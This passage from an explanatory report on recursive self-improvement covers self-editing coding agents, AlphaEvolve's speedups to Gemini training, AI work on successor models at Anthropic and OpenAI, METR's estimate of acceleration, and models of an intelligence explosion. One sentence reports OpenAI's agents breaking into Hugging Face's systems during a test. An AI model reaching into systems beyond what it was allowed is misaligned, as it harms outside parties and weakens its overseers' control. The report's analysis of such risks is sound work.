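and expands the family with the highest draw. The draws centre roughly on the family's success rate and vary less as results accumulate, so a family with few results still gets an occasional chance. The constant κ controls how much they vary. The system also tests agents one task at a time and can stop spending money on a poor agent early, whereas the DGM gives every working agent at least 60 tasks.

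*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Wang et al., 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew each agent's true value as an ancestor could imitate the original Gödel machine. But that value depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so the practical system has to estimate it from the few that do. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this estimate will be good.

### Making the improver editable

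The DGM is based on the assumption that an agent that gets better at the benchmark will also get better at editing itself. This is plausible for programming benchmarks, because editing its own code is a programming task, but getting better at writing poetry wouldn't help an agent edit itself in the same way.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to remove this assumption. Some of them had worked on the DGM, and they identify its fixed diagnosis step as a bottleneck. They put the part that solves tasks and the part that makes changes into a single program, which can edit both. If they had added a separate program to improve the diagnosis step, something would then have had to improve that program.

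The new system, DGM-Hyperagents, improved about as much as the DGM on Polyglot, although nobody had designed its improver specifically for coding. It also got better at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for training robots, two tasks on which earlier self-improving systems did poorly unless people customised them. Among other changes, the agents added a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance.

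The best evidence of recursion comes from moving the improver to a new subject. Researchers took agents that had evolved on paper reviews and robotics and had them produce agents to grade solutions to Olympiad-level maths problems, and they remained effective. When the researchers transferred the task-solving and improving parts separately, nearly all the benefit came from the improving part. This is a more direct test than the DGM's, because skill at reviewing papers can't explain the result.

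Even so, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues don't claim that improvement accelerated. The language model, tasks and scoring stayed fixed, as did the method of choosing parents in the main experiments.

### Comparing failures

The DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine base each edit on one failed attempt at one task. A single failure can have many causes, so the agent may fix the wrong thing. The Mendel Gödel Machine adds two kinds of edit that use more of the archive:

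- The agent compares its attempts at two different tasks and looks for a recurring weakness.
- The agent compares its failed attempt with another family's attempt at the same task. If the other agent succeeded, the first one tries to work out what it did differently and writes its own version.

Suppose one failed task depends on features 1 to 5 of the agent's code, and another depends on features 4 to 8. If one faulty feature caused both failures, it must be feature 4 or 5. A random guess then has a one-in-two chance of finding the fault, compared with one in five using either failure alone. If the failures had separate causes, however, the agent would be wrong to search only those two features.

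Liu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model where the evidence is sound, comparisons make a successful fix more likely. In their simulations, their method improved faster than the older ones. But they assumed that edits based on comparisons succeed more often, so the simulations mostly show how much that advantage would help.

The benchmark results are stronger evidence. The system raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion weights, from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing the model. That is higher than the public leaderboard score of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, which didn't use the evolved scaffold. The comparison shows that a scaffold can make up for a large difference in model size on this kind of task, but not that the smaller model is better.

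The same scaffold scored 96.9% with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That leaves so few unsolved tasks that Polyglot is nearly useless for measuring further progress.

### Evolution without running the tasks

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong et al., 2026) presents ELITE, a system that uses no benchmark scores while it evolves. Schmidhuber, who once required proof of every rewrite, is a co-author.

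ELITE reads the current agent's code and proposes several improvements. It builds each one separately from the same parent and discards any version that fails basic checks, such as whether the program starts. It then reads the surviving versions to see which changes overlap, conflict or work well together, and combines a compatible set into one new agent. If that agent passes a stricter set of checks, it becomes the next parent. The checks show that the new agent works as software, but they don't measure whether it has become better at programming.

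On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of software problems, ELITE improved its starting agent from 60.0% to 85.6%:

| System | Final score | Time to evolve, relative to ELITE |
|---|---|---|
| ELITE | 85.6% | 1 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 8.8 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 3.2 |

Each of the 60 tasks is worth 1.7 points, so the final scores differ by at most two tasks, which is too few to show which system is best.

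ELITE had no benchmark scores to fit during evolution because it used no benchmark tasks, yet it did about as well as the systems that used them. Coding agents can evidently make large general improvements without fitting to a benchmark. The result also casts doubt on how much the DGM's testing contributed in this experiment, since having a language model judge the code worked nearly as well.

That judgement may not be enough once the obvious improvements have been made. A language model can draw on what many people have written about building coding agents, but it would have less to draw on for a design nobody had tried. The simple checks were also essential, because performance collapsed when Ren, Rong and colleagues stopped filtering out versions that didn't work. They still had to run a benchmark at the end to find out whether the evolved agent was better.

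### The cost of checking

Testing was probably the largest item in the DGM's $22,000 bill. Zhang and colleagues estimate that testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs $350. About 41 of the 80 children could still edit code and went through that test, so those tests cost roughly $14,000, not counting the longer tests for the best agents.

Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured this kind of overhead in three other systems that rewrite their scaffolds or stored skills. They gave each system a long series of tasks and counted the tokens it used on the tasks and on improving itself. All three systems used more tokens on improving themselves than on the tasks. Checking accounted for 74.8% of the improvement tokens in Meta-Harness, 78.1% in EvoSkill and 93.6% in RRSI.

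They compared these systems with an agent that only kept a short note. After every four tasks, it revised the note in light of its recent failures, and it never tested whether the new note was better. These are the results on 89 command-line tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the language model:

| Method | Tasks solved | Millions of tokens, including improvement |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 69.7% | 186 |
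| Short note | 78.7% | 215 |
| Meta-Harness | 77.5% | 763 |
| RRSI | 74.2% | 606 |
| EvoSkill | 71.9% | 899 |

On two sets of tasks and with two language models, the note-keeping agent solved at least as many tasks as each of the three systems and used about two-thirds fewer tokens. This is strong evidence that an elaborate method should have to outperform a simple one before anyone adopts it.

It is weaker evidence that checking wastes money. Token counts may overstate the cost, because most of the tokens used for improvement were input, and providers may charge less for input they have stored from an earlier request. Zhang, Li and Wang also adapted EvoSkill to repeatedly retest its old programs as new tasks arrived, which the original method doesn't do. They ran the command-line tasks in only one order, and another order might give different results.

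Whether self-improvement saves tokens overall also depends on the number of tasks. In the table's experiment, Meta-Harness used 184 million tokens to solve the tasks, 30 million fewer than the note-keeping agent, but it used another 578 million on improvement. If it stopped improving and kept saving tokens at the same rate, it would need about 1,700 tasks to make up for those 578 million. A company might run that many tasks in a day, but a single user might never reach that number. The DGM's cost is also easier to justify for an agent that thousands of people will use.

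### The model stays the same

None of these systems changes its language model, so they can improve themselves only by making better use of abilities the model already has. A scaffold can let the model try again, remember an earlier mistake or edit a file more precisely, but it can't make up for every kind of reasoning the model is bad at.

The DGM's results suggest that its first scaffold left much of the model's ability unused. With that scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better on SWE-bench than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it solved three times as many tasks with the evolved scaffold. Such gains should shrink as the scaffold improves. The DGM's best SWE-bench agent did about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's team had confirmed, but worse than the leading closed agents. On Polyglot, it did far better than Aider, a coding agent that people had developed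 for over a year.

Better models may also need less of a scaffold. Zhang and colleagues accept this for current coding benchmarks, but expect harder tasks to still need things like external memory and several agents working in parallel.

"Darwin Gödel Machine: Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents" suggests that future agents could rewrite the code that trains their own language model. Such an agent could improve the model that does most of its reasoning, but it would have to train a model to test each change. The researchers left this out of their experiments because of the computing it would take.

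## AI systems at work on their successors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

An agent can improve the code that trains its language model without training a new model to test every change. In 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve did this by improving one small piece of code that it could test separately. That code helps to train Gemini, the family of language models AlphaEvolve runs on. OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, have since handed much of the everyday work on new models to their existing ones. People still direct that work, so the system that improves itself is the whole laboratory, including its staff, models and computers. Yampolskiy would call this indirect improvement.

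### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs and improves them by trial and selection, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does with agents. But it works on a program that the user supplies, not on its own code. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. A person writes instructions, a starting program and an *evaluator*, which is code that scores any program AlphaEvolve proposes.
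2. AlphaEvolve picks programs from its collection and puts them into a prompt.
3. Language models propose changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs and scores the new programs. The best correct ones join the collection, and the process returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve chooses which programs to keep by features such as length and complexity as well as by score, so a different kind of program can survive even if it isn't the fastest. If it kept only the highest-scoring programs, the collection could soon fill up with near-copies of one program. In step 3 it uses two models. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the faster Gemini Flash supplies a wide range of ideas and the more powerful Gemini Pro supplies better ones.

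Training a language model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, called matrices. A chip has to split each multiplication into smaller blocks, and its speed depends on how it does so. Finding a fast split suits AlphaEvolve because an evaluator only has to check that the answer is right and measure how long it took. AlphaEvolve found a split that made one such routine 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

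The second number is much smaller because the routine took up only a small part of the training time. A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so this one must have accounted for roughly 5% of the total. Even if AlphaEvolve had cut the routine's running time to zero, the training would have taken only about 5% less time.

Google DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve to improve how Google assigns jobs to the computers in its data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve found a version of another widely used language-model routine that is up to 32.5% faster, and removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's chips. These are the company's own measurements, but speed and correctness are unusually easy to measure.

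Gemini models have therefore helped to train later Gemini models. But a 1% saving by itself is like having 1% more chips, which does not count as recursion by Yampolskiy's test. Recursion would require better models to make AlphaEvolve better at finding savings. Google DeepMind expects this to happen, especially as the models improve at coding.

People also have to decide what AlphaEvolve should optimise, and this can take much longer than writing an evaluator for matrix multiplication. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, experts spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions. Many of these details became clear only after the experts saw the first results.

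### Round the loop

A new model begins with research ideas, which researchers turn into code and test in small experiments. They include the ones that work in a full training run, then evaluate the finished model and decide whether to release it. Even before its release, the new model can help develop the next one.

#### Ideas

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) defines this as a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher days. Defining those tasks is an important part of the research, and someone has to do it before the system can start.

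OpenAI also sorted its coding agents' work into six phases, from choosing a research direction to communicating the findings. Agent use increased across the phases between January and August, but agents were still rarely used for high-level planning, and people still set the priorities.

Anthropic's figure sounds more advanced. The company reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude still works under human supervision when it "leads", and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure also measures Claude's share of the work, which is different from its share of the important decisions. Both companies seem close to the third of Yudkowsky's four stages, in which the AI does a significant amount of the work but people's creativity drives most of the progress.

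In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on less well-defined research by giving them the questions from two unpublished papers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with an OpenAI model had a similar outcome. The authors knew the questions better than anyone, though they may have preferred their own answers. The tests show that an agent can complete every technical step without producing research that experts accept, but two cases can't establish how often agents fail at such research.

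#### Code

AI does the largest share of the work at this stage. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, or accepted into its shared programs, in May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The engineers now mostly direct and review the work.

Anthropic also reported a 76% success rate for Claude on the company's hardest and least-specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited these figures, and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

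#### Experiments

OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 days of agent work for every eight-hour day of human work. In June, the agents' total was still below the human total. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

These figures measure effort, so an agent that spends a day on a dead end adds a day to the total. More than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had made more computing available as well as more agents, so the increase can't be attributed to the agents alone.

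#### The training run

Anthropic regularly tests how much faster each new Claude model can make a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is a large improvement in skill, but the test code evidently left much room for improvement. Engineers have usually worked much more on the code a laboratory uses every day, which is why AlphaEvolve's 23% speedup was worth announcing.

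METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and studies their risks, investigated Anthropic in autumn 2026. It concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely on its own, as CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports.

#### Evaluation and release

Agents at OpenAI help to analyse results, but people assess the results, decide whether to develop or deploy a system, and can stop the loop. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning while it improved security and monitoring.

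Evaluation gets harder as the models improve. Anthropic warned in its August 2026 Risk Report that its most concrete tests were beginning to "saturate", according to Benzinga (2026). Like Polyglot, the tests could no longer measure progress well, so Anthropic became less confident in its estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research.

### What eight times as much code is worth

Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The true gain is harder to estimate.

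Suppose a researcher used to spend four hours a day coding and four hours deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If every project needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, she could finish at most twice as many projects, and merge at most twice as much code, even if coding took no time.

But Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much. In a note that METR (2026) published in July, Thomas Kwa takes this as evidence that the proportions aren't fixed. Researchers can use cheap code to replace some of their other work, for example by trying five versions of an idea when they would once have thought hard about which to try. He uses a standard model from economics in which such replacement is possible but each extra piece of code is worth less than the one before:

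$$\text{researcher's output, relative to before} = M^{\beta}$$

*M* is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, output rises by a factor of 2.83. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic can do, and that help with other tasks would raise the figure further.

The conclusion depends heavily on both numbers. If coding used to take a quarter of the time, the factor falls to 1.68. If half the new code is padding, so that useful code has increased only fourfold, the factor falls to 2. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, but language models can easily write a long program where a short one would do. He labels the note as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. A reader who works on commercial products commented that his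 team now tests more ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

Even if each researcher produces 2.83 times as much, the models may not improve 2.83 times as fast. Researchers share a limited number of chips, and a week-long experiment still takes a week however quickly someone wrote its code. To find out how much faster the whole laboratory is progressing, one has to measure the models it produces.

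### METR's measurement of the whole laboratory

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, at Anthropic's invitation, a small METR team reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on training compute, staffing and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. If the score had been rising by 10 points a year, for example, and now rises by 19, then progress is 1.9 times as fast. METR published several estimates:

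| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from other laboratories | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but possibly 1.3 or 3 |

Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Outsiders who look only at public models will therefore tend to see less acceleration.

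METR acknowledges that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the present pace look more impressive than it is. The estimate is lower when other laboratories' models are included, which would fit that explanation. The index also consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check. AI is easiest to train and test on such tasks, so the improvement on messier work may be smaller.

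#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speedup. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

This effect is smaller than "80%" may sound. If progress sped up from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so without the added help from AI, progress would be about 1.18 times the old pace. That added help would make progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1.9 / 1.18), on top of the help that earlier models already gave.

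The staff's own estimates are far higher. In informal polls in October, employees who used the most capable internal model gave an average estimate of around 12 times their normal productivity, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, their estimate had been about half that. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

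Earlier surveys of this kind also drew doubts. In the spring, employees had reported a fourfold productivity gain with Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would make the AI as useful as having everyone work at four times their normal speed, in meetings and while thinking as well as while coding, which the post calls very unlikely. In a May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

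The benchmark scores are the better evidence that Anthropic has sped up, because they don't depend on anyone's impression of their own productivity. But they don't show the cause. To assess that, METR relied partly on evidence that readers can't see.

#### The missing evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from the report, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to read it.

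Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In his statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them because the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to develop AI faster. This is a reasonable concern, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement instead of an argument.

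In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi interprets METR as implying that the full case is stronger than the published one. That may be true, but nobody outside the two organisations can confirm it. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

The August Risk Report shows why outside access matters anyway. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and judged that the public report understated the acceleration.

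A company's safety rules can depend on whether a result is 1.97 or 2, even though the difference is negligible as a measurement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands against its safety policy.

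## How far and how fast self-improvement can go

METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but the pace may not keep rising. Self-improvement could reach a limit that no program can pass, or each improvement could take so much more work than the last that progress slows.

### Can a program write a better one?

A lathe is more complex than the screws it makes. The mathematician John von Neumann thought that only simple machines are limited to making things simpler than themselves. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he describes a critical size below which synthesis is "degenerative" and above which it can become "explosive", with each machine building others more complex than itself.

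Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine has a description of the whole machine and a constructor that can build anything from a suitable description. The constructor builds a new machine from the description, then puts a copy of the description into it. If someone adds a part to the description, every later generation has that part too. The constructor therefore doesn't have to be more complex than what it builds. But the design provides no way to determine which additions would be improvements, or what the critical size for intelligence is.

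Hall asks whether intelligence has a similar threshold. He calls a learning system "universal" if it can improve itself without limit, and he isn't sure people qualify. Someone who can build a machine as intelligent as herself may not be able to build a more intelligent one. If her machine ran a thousand times as fast, it could read a book in a second, but it might still never understand anything she couldn't.

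The case against universality rests partly on experience. So many learning programs had stalled at a low level that some researchers called unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall replies that evolution didn't stop at single-celled life, although it faced the same difficulty as AM, that the number of possible changes grows with the complexity of the design. He also infers that modern humans had crossed a threshold, because the Neanderthals' technology hardly changed in 100,000 years although their brains were larger than ours.

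The argument from evolution is better, since nobody knows why Neanderthal technology changed so slowly. But evolution had a whole planet where designs could be tested, so its success doesn't show that a program could do the same inside a computer.

#### Information and computing time

Kolmogorov complexity makes this doubt more precise. The complexity *K* of a program is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Suppose a program *P* receives no input and rewrites itself *n* times. Anyone can reproduce the final version, *P_n*, by running *P* and stopping it after *n* rewrites, so

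$$K(P_n) \le K(P) + 2\log_2 n + c$$

where *c* is a constant that covers the instructions for doing this. Apart from *c*, a million rewrites can add at most about 40 bits, which is five letters of text. The program seems unable to become much more than it was at the start.

However, complexity doesn't measure ability. A short program can become very capable if it has enough computing time. A billion random bits are enormously complex but do nothing useful. The rules of chess fit on a page, and Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* mentions that AlphaZero mastered the game in four hours of training. It learned by playing against itself, without any human games. The inequality also stops applying to a program that reads text or runs experiments, because the program is taking in new information.

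#### What no checker can decide

Rice's theorem limits the acceptance rule. Under the theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

No checker can always tell whether a mail sorter files every message correctly. For any program X, we can write a sorter that first runs X and then files the mail correctly. This sorter works if and only if X finishes, so a checker that was always right about sorters could also tell whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

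No acceptance rule can therefore let through every improvement and nothing else. A system can reject whatever it can't check, as the Gödel machine does, or accept some mistakes, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. Neither Rice's theorem nor the argument from complexity puts a limit near human intelligence, so the rate of improvement probably matters more than these limits.

### A simple model of the rate

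Let *S* be the level of the software, such as how much a system can do with a fixed number of chips. Let *E* be all the research effort that has gone into it so far. The model has two assumptions:

$$S = E^{\,r} \qquad\qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = kS$$

The first means that each doubling of total effort doubles the software's quality *r* times. *The AI explosion might never happen* defines *r* this way. The second means that AI does all the research, so software that is twice as good does twice as much research per month. The constant *k* only sets the units.

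To double *S*, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the software is also twice as good, and supplies that effort twice as fast. The ratio of one doubling time to the previous one is therefore

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{(1-r)/r}$$

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two depend on *r* as follows:

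| *r* | Effort for each doubling, relative to the last | Months for the first three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 12, 8.5, 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 12, 24, 48 |

With *r* = 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. No real system could do that, so the model must fail before then. With *r* = 0.5, the software is only eight times as good after seven years.

In the first row, each doubling takes 41% more work than the last but still finishes sooner. So a sceptic can't rule out acceleration just by showing that ideas are getting harder to find. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same general point, that improvements can take more and more work while progress accelerates in calendar time.

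Gradual progress is more plausible than Yudkowsky suggested in 2008, when he argued that self-improvement would either level off or accelerate explosively because steady progress would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. In this model, doublings are perfectly steady only if *r* is exactly 1, but if *r* is close to 1, the pace changes slowly. After ten doublings, the software would be a thousand times as good as at the start, and the next doubling would take 26 months with *r* = 0.9 and a little over 6 months with *r* = 1.1.

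### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is computing power for experiments. To find out whether an idea improves training, researchers usually have to train something. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If the software doubles and the number of chips doesn't, twice as many ideas compete for the same computing power. Better judgement about which ideas to test might make up for this, but nobody knows by how much. The paper describes an attempt to measure it from companies' spending as inconclusive.

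Other inputs could also run short:

- *Data.* AI can write endless maths problems and keep the ones whose answers check out. It can't do this as easily for work that is hard to check.
- *People.* New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains a result by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones. Growth runs away only if machines do all the inventing. If people still have to do an important part, growth stays steady.
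- *Improvable parts.* If AI can improve only some steps of training, the other steps limit the total gain, as they did with AlphaEvolve's faster routine. Cunningham and colleagues expect such cases to cause temporary "growth spurts".

The model also assumes that improvements take effect immediately, but a new AI takes time to train. Toby Ord calls this delay the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the delay shrinks rapidly towards zero. With *r* = 2, the formula predicts that the ninth doubling will take about three weeks, so it has already failed by then if every new generation takes at least a month. Progress could still be faster than exponential if the improvement factor grows with each generation.

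Some of the omissions work in the other direction. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect this feedback to be slower than feedback through software.

### The dispute over a runaway

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first ultraintelligent machine. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, accepts that this claim needs an argument. He thinks whether an explosion follows depends on how much an AI's improvements help it improve itself further.

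Yudkowsky illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It took that long only because a few of the neutrons appeared after a delay. Without the delay, the same multiplication would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. He doesn't treat the reactor as evidence about AI, but it is a good example of why Ord's generation time matters.

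In the case Yudkowsky calls a "fizzle", an amount of work *w* produces an improvement of only log *w*. If *w* is 1,000, the first improvement is 6.908 (using natural logarithms). Adding that to *w* raises the next improvement only to 6.915, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing.

Yudkowsky's main evidence that self-improvement would not fizzle out is human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step before it, though it might have if better brains required exponentially more selection. He admits that this argument is "incredibly oversimplified". Changes that were easy for evolution may also be hard for engineers.

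He also argues that economic history is a poor guide, because human culture is self-improving only in his weak sense. This is a good reason not to extrapolate from past growth, but it doesn't show that the returns for AI would be high.

#### Hanson

The economist Robin Hanson has argued with Yudkowsky about this since 2008. Yudkowsky attributes to him, without his confirmation, the view that no single AI would contribute more than a tiny fraction of the world's progress. On this view, AI would speed up the whole economy, which Hanson once predicted would double in a month to a year. That is still very fast, so the two disagree less about speed than about whether one system could get far ahead of everyone else.

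In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson identifies one of the main disagreements, which is whether intelligence consists of a few general ways of learning or a great many particular skills that each take work to develop. If the first view is right, an AI that became brilliant at maths and coding could quickly learn nearly everything else. Hanson thinks the second is more likely. Language models offer some support for both views. One training procedure gave them an unusually wide range of skills, but their training data already contained examples of most of those skills.

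Hanson also points out that total pay for programmers hasn't noticeably risen, though he says economists would predict a rise if AI made programmers much more productive. This is weak evidence, because companies might use AI in place of programmers, and total pay could then fall even as productivity rose.

The model that Cunningham and colleagues use allows for the possibility Hanson raised, that the skills needed to improve AI algorithms accelerate while the broader skills that matter to the economy don't.

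#### Chollet

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, objected in 2017 that runaway growth in intelligence can't happen by itself because intelligence depends on its surroundings. A person's abilities come largely from tools, language and other people's knowledge, and a better brain alone would soon run into other limits. He added that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, but in his view progress has been roughly linear.

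Yudkowsky's distinction partly addresses the example of science, because better instruments don't make scientists more intelligent. It doesn't address the first point, because a rapidly improving AI would still have to wait for chips and experiments.

A 2018 post from Princeton's CITP makes a similar case from chess, where extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains, and calls it very plausible that designing machines is like this too. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research to mathematics instead. AI suddenly became very good at maths, and Patel thinks a persistent AI would find many easy gains in AI research too. That would explain a sudden acceleration, but easy gains eventually run out.

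### Estimates since 2025

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that the feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote it, has put the probability of runaway improvement in software alone at about 65%, though he doesn't expect it to last indefinitely.

To estimate *r*, one can divide the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have been tripling every year, which gives *r* = 1. But the estimates they collect for software vary widely. If research effort triples in every case, they imply the following:

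| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pre-training of small models | 0.37 |
| 2.5 times | Pre-training of the largest models | 0.83 |
| 3 times | Pre-training | 1 |
| 3.5 times | All stages | 1.14 |
| 10 times | All stages | 2.10 |

These values range from a steep slowdown to a runaway, so we can't conclude much from them. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion also summarises, find that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last. In the simple model, that would be true even if *r* were 2.

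#### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues also drop the assumption that software twice as good does twice as much research. They ask when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in staff or chips, which they call "self-sustaining acceleration". By their figures, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. With *r* = 1, acceleration is self-sustaining only if that gain at least doubles the amount of research, which requires roughly 15% more research for each point.

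They then estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was still unclear. Spread over those 16 points, the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview comes to about 9% per point, well below the threshold. The staff's figure is probably too high, so the true return may be lower still. To reach the threshold over 16 points, they would have had to become nearly 12 times as productive. (Their October estimates were about that high, but for a more capable model.)

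The average could also hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the return on those points would be 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note for METR (2026), two of them write that the most uncertain link is the extent to which more capable models speed up the discovery of better algorithms.

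#### Naam

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, from September 2026, he estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, whereas the 9% figure would need to rise by a factor of less than two. The choice of survey could explain most of this difference. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. With those numbers in place of Anthropic's fourfold gain, the feedback would have to be about four to seven times as strong.

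Naam's most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. They reached an 80% success rate on tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas Claude Mythos Preview reached the same rate on three-hour tasks in METR's coding tests. Naam acknowledges that the tasks aren't comparable. Researchers may also step in when an agent would eventually have succeeded alone, so the records could understate what the models can do. Even so, the records are a good reason not to treat benchmark results as a measure of how well models can automate research.

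Running more agents might not close the gap. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam finds that many agents working in parallel can solve a set of problems faster, but that adding more soon brings little improvement on the hardest ones. He says he would like more experimental data on this.

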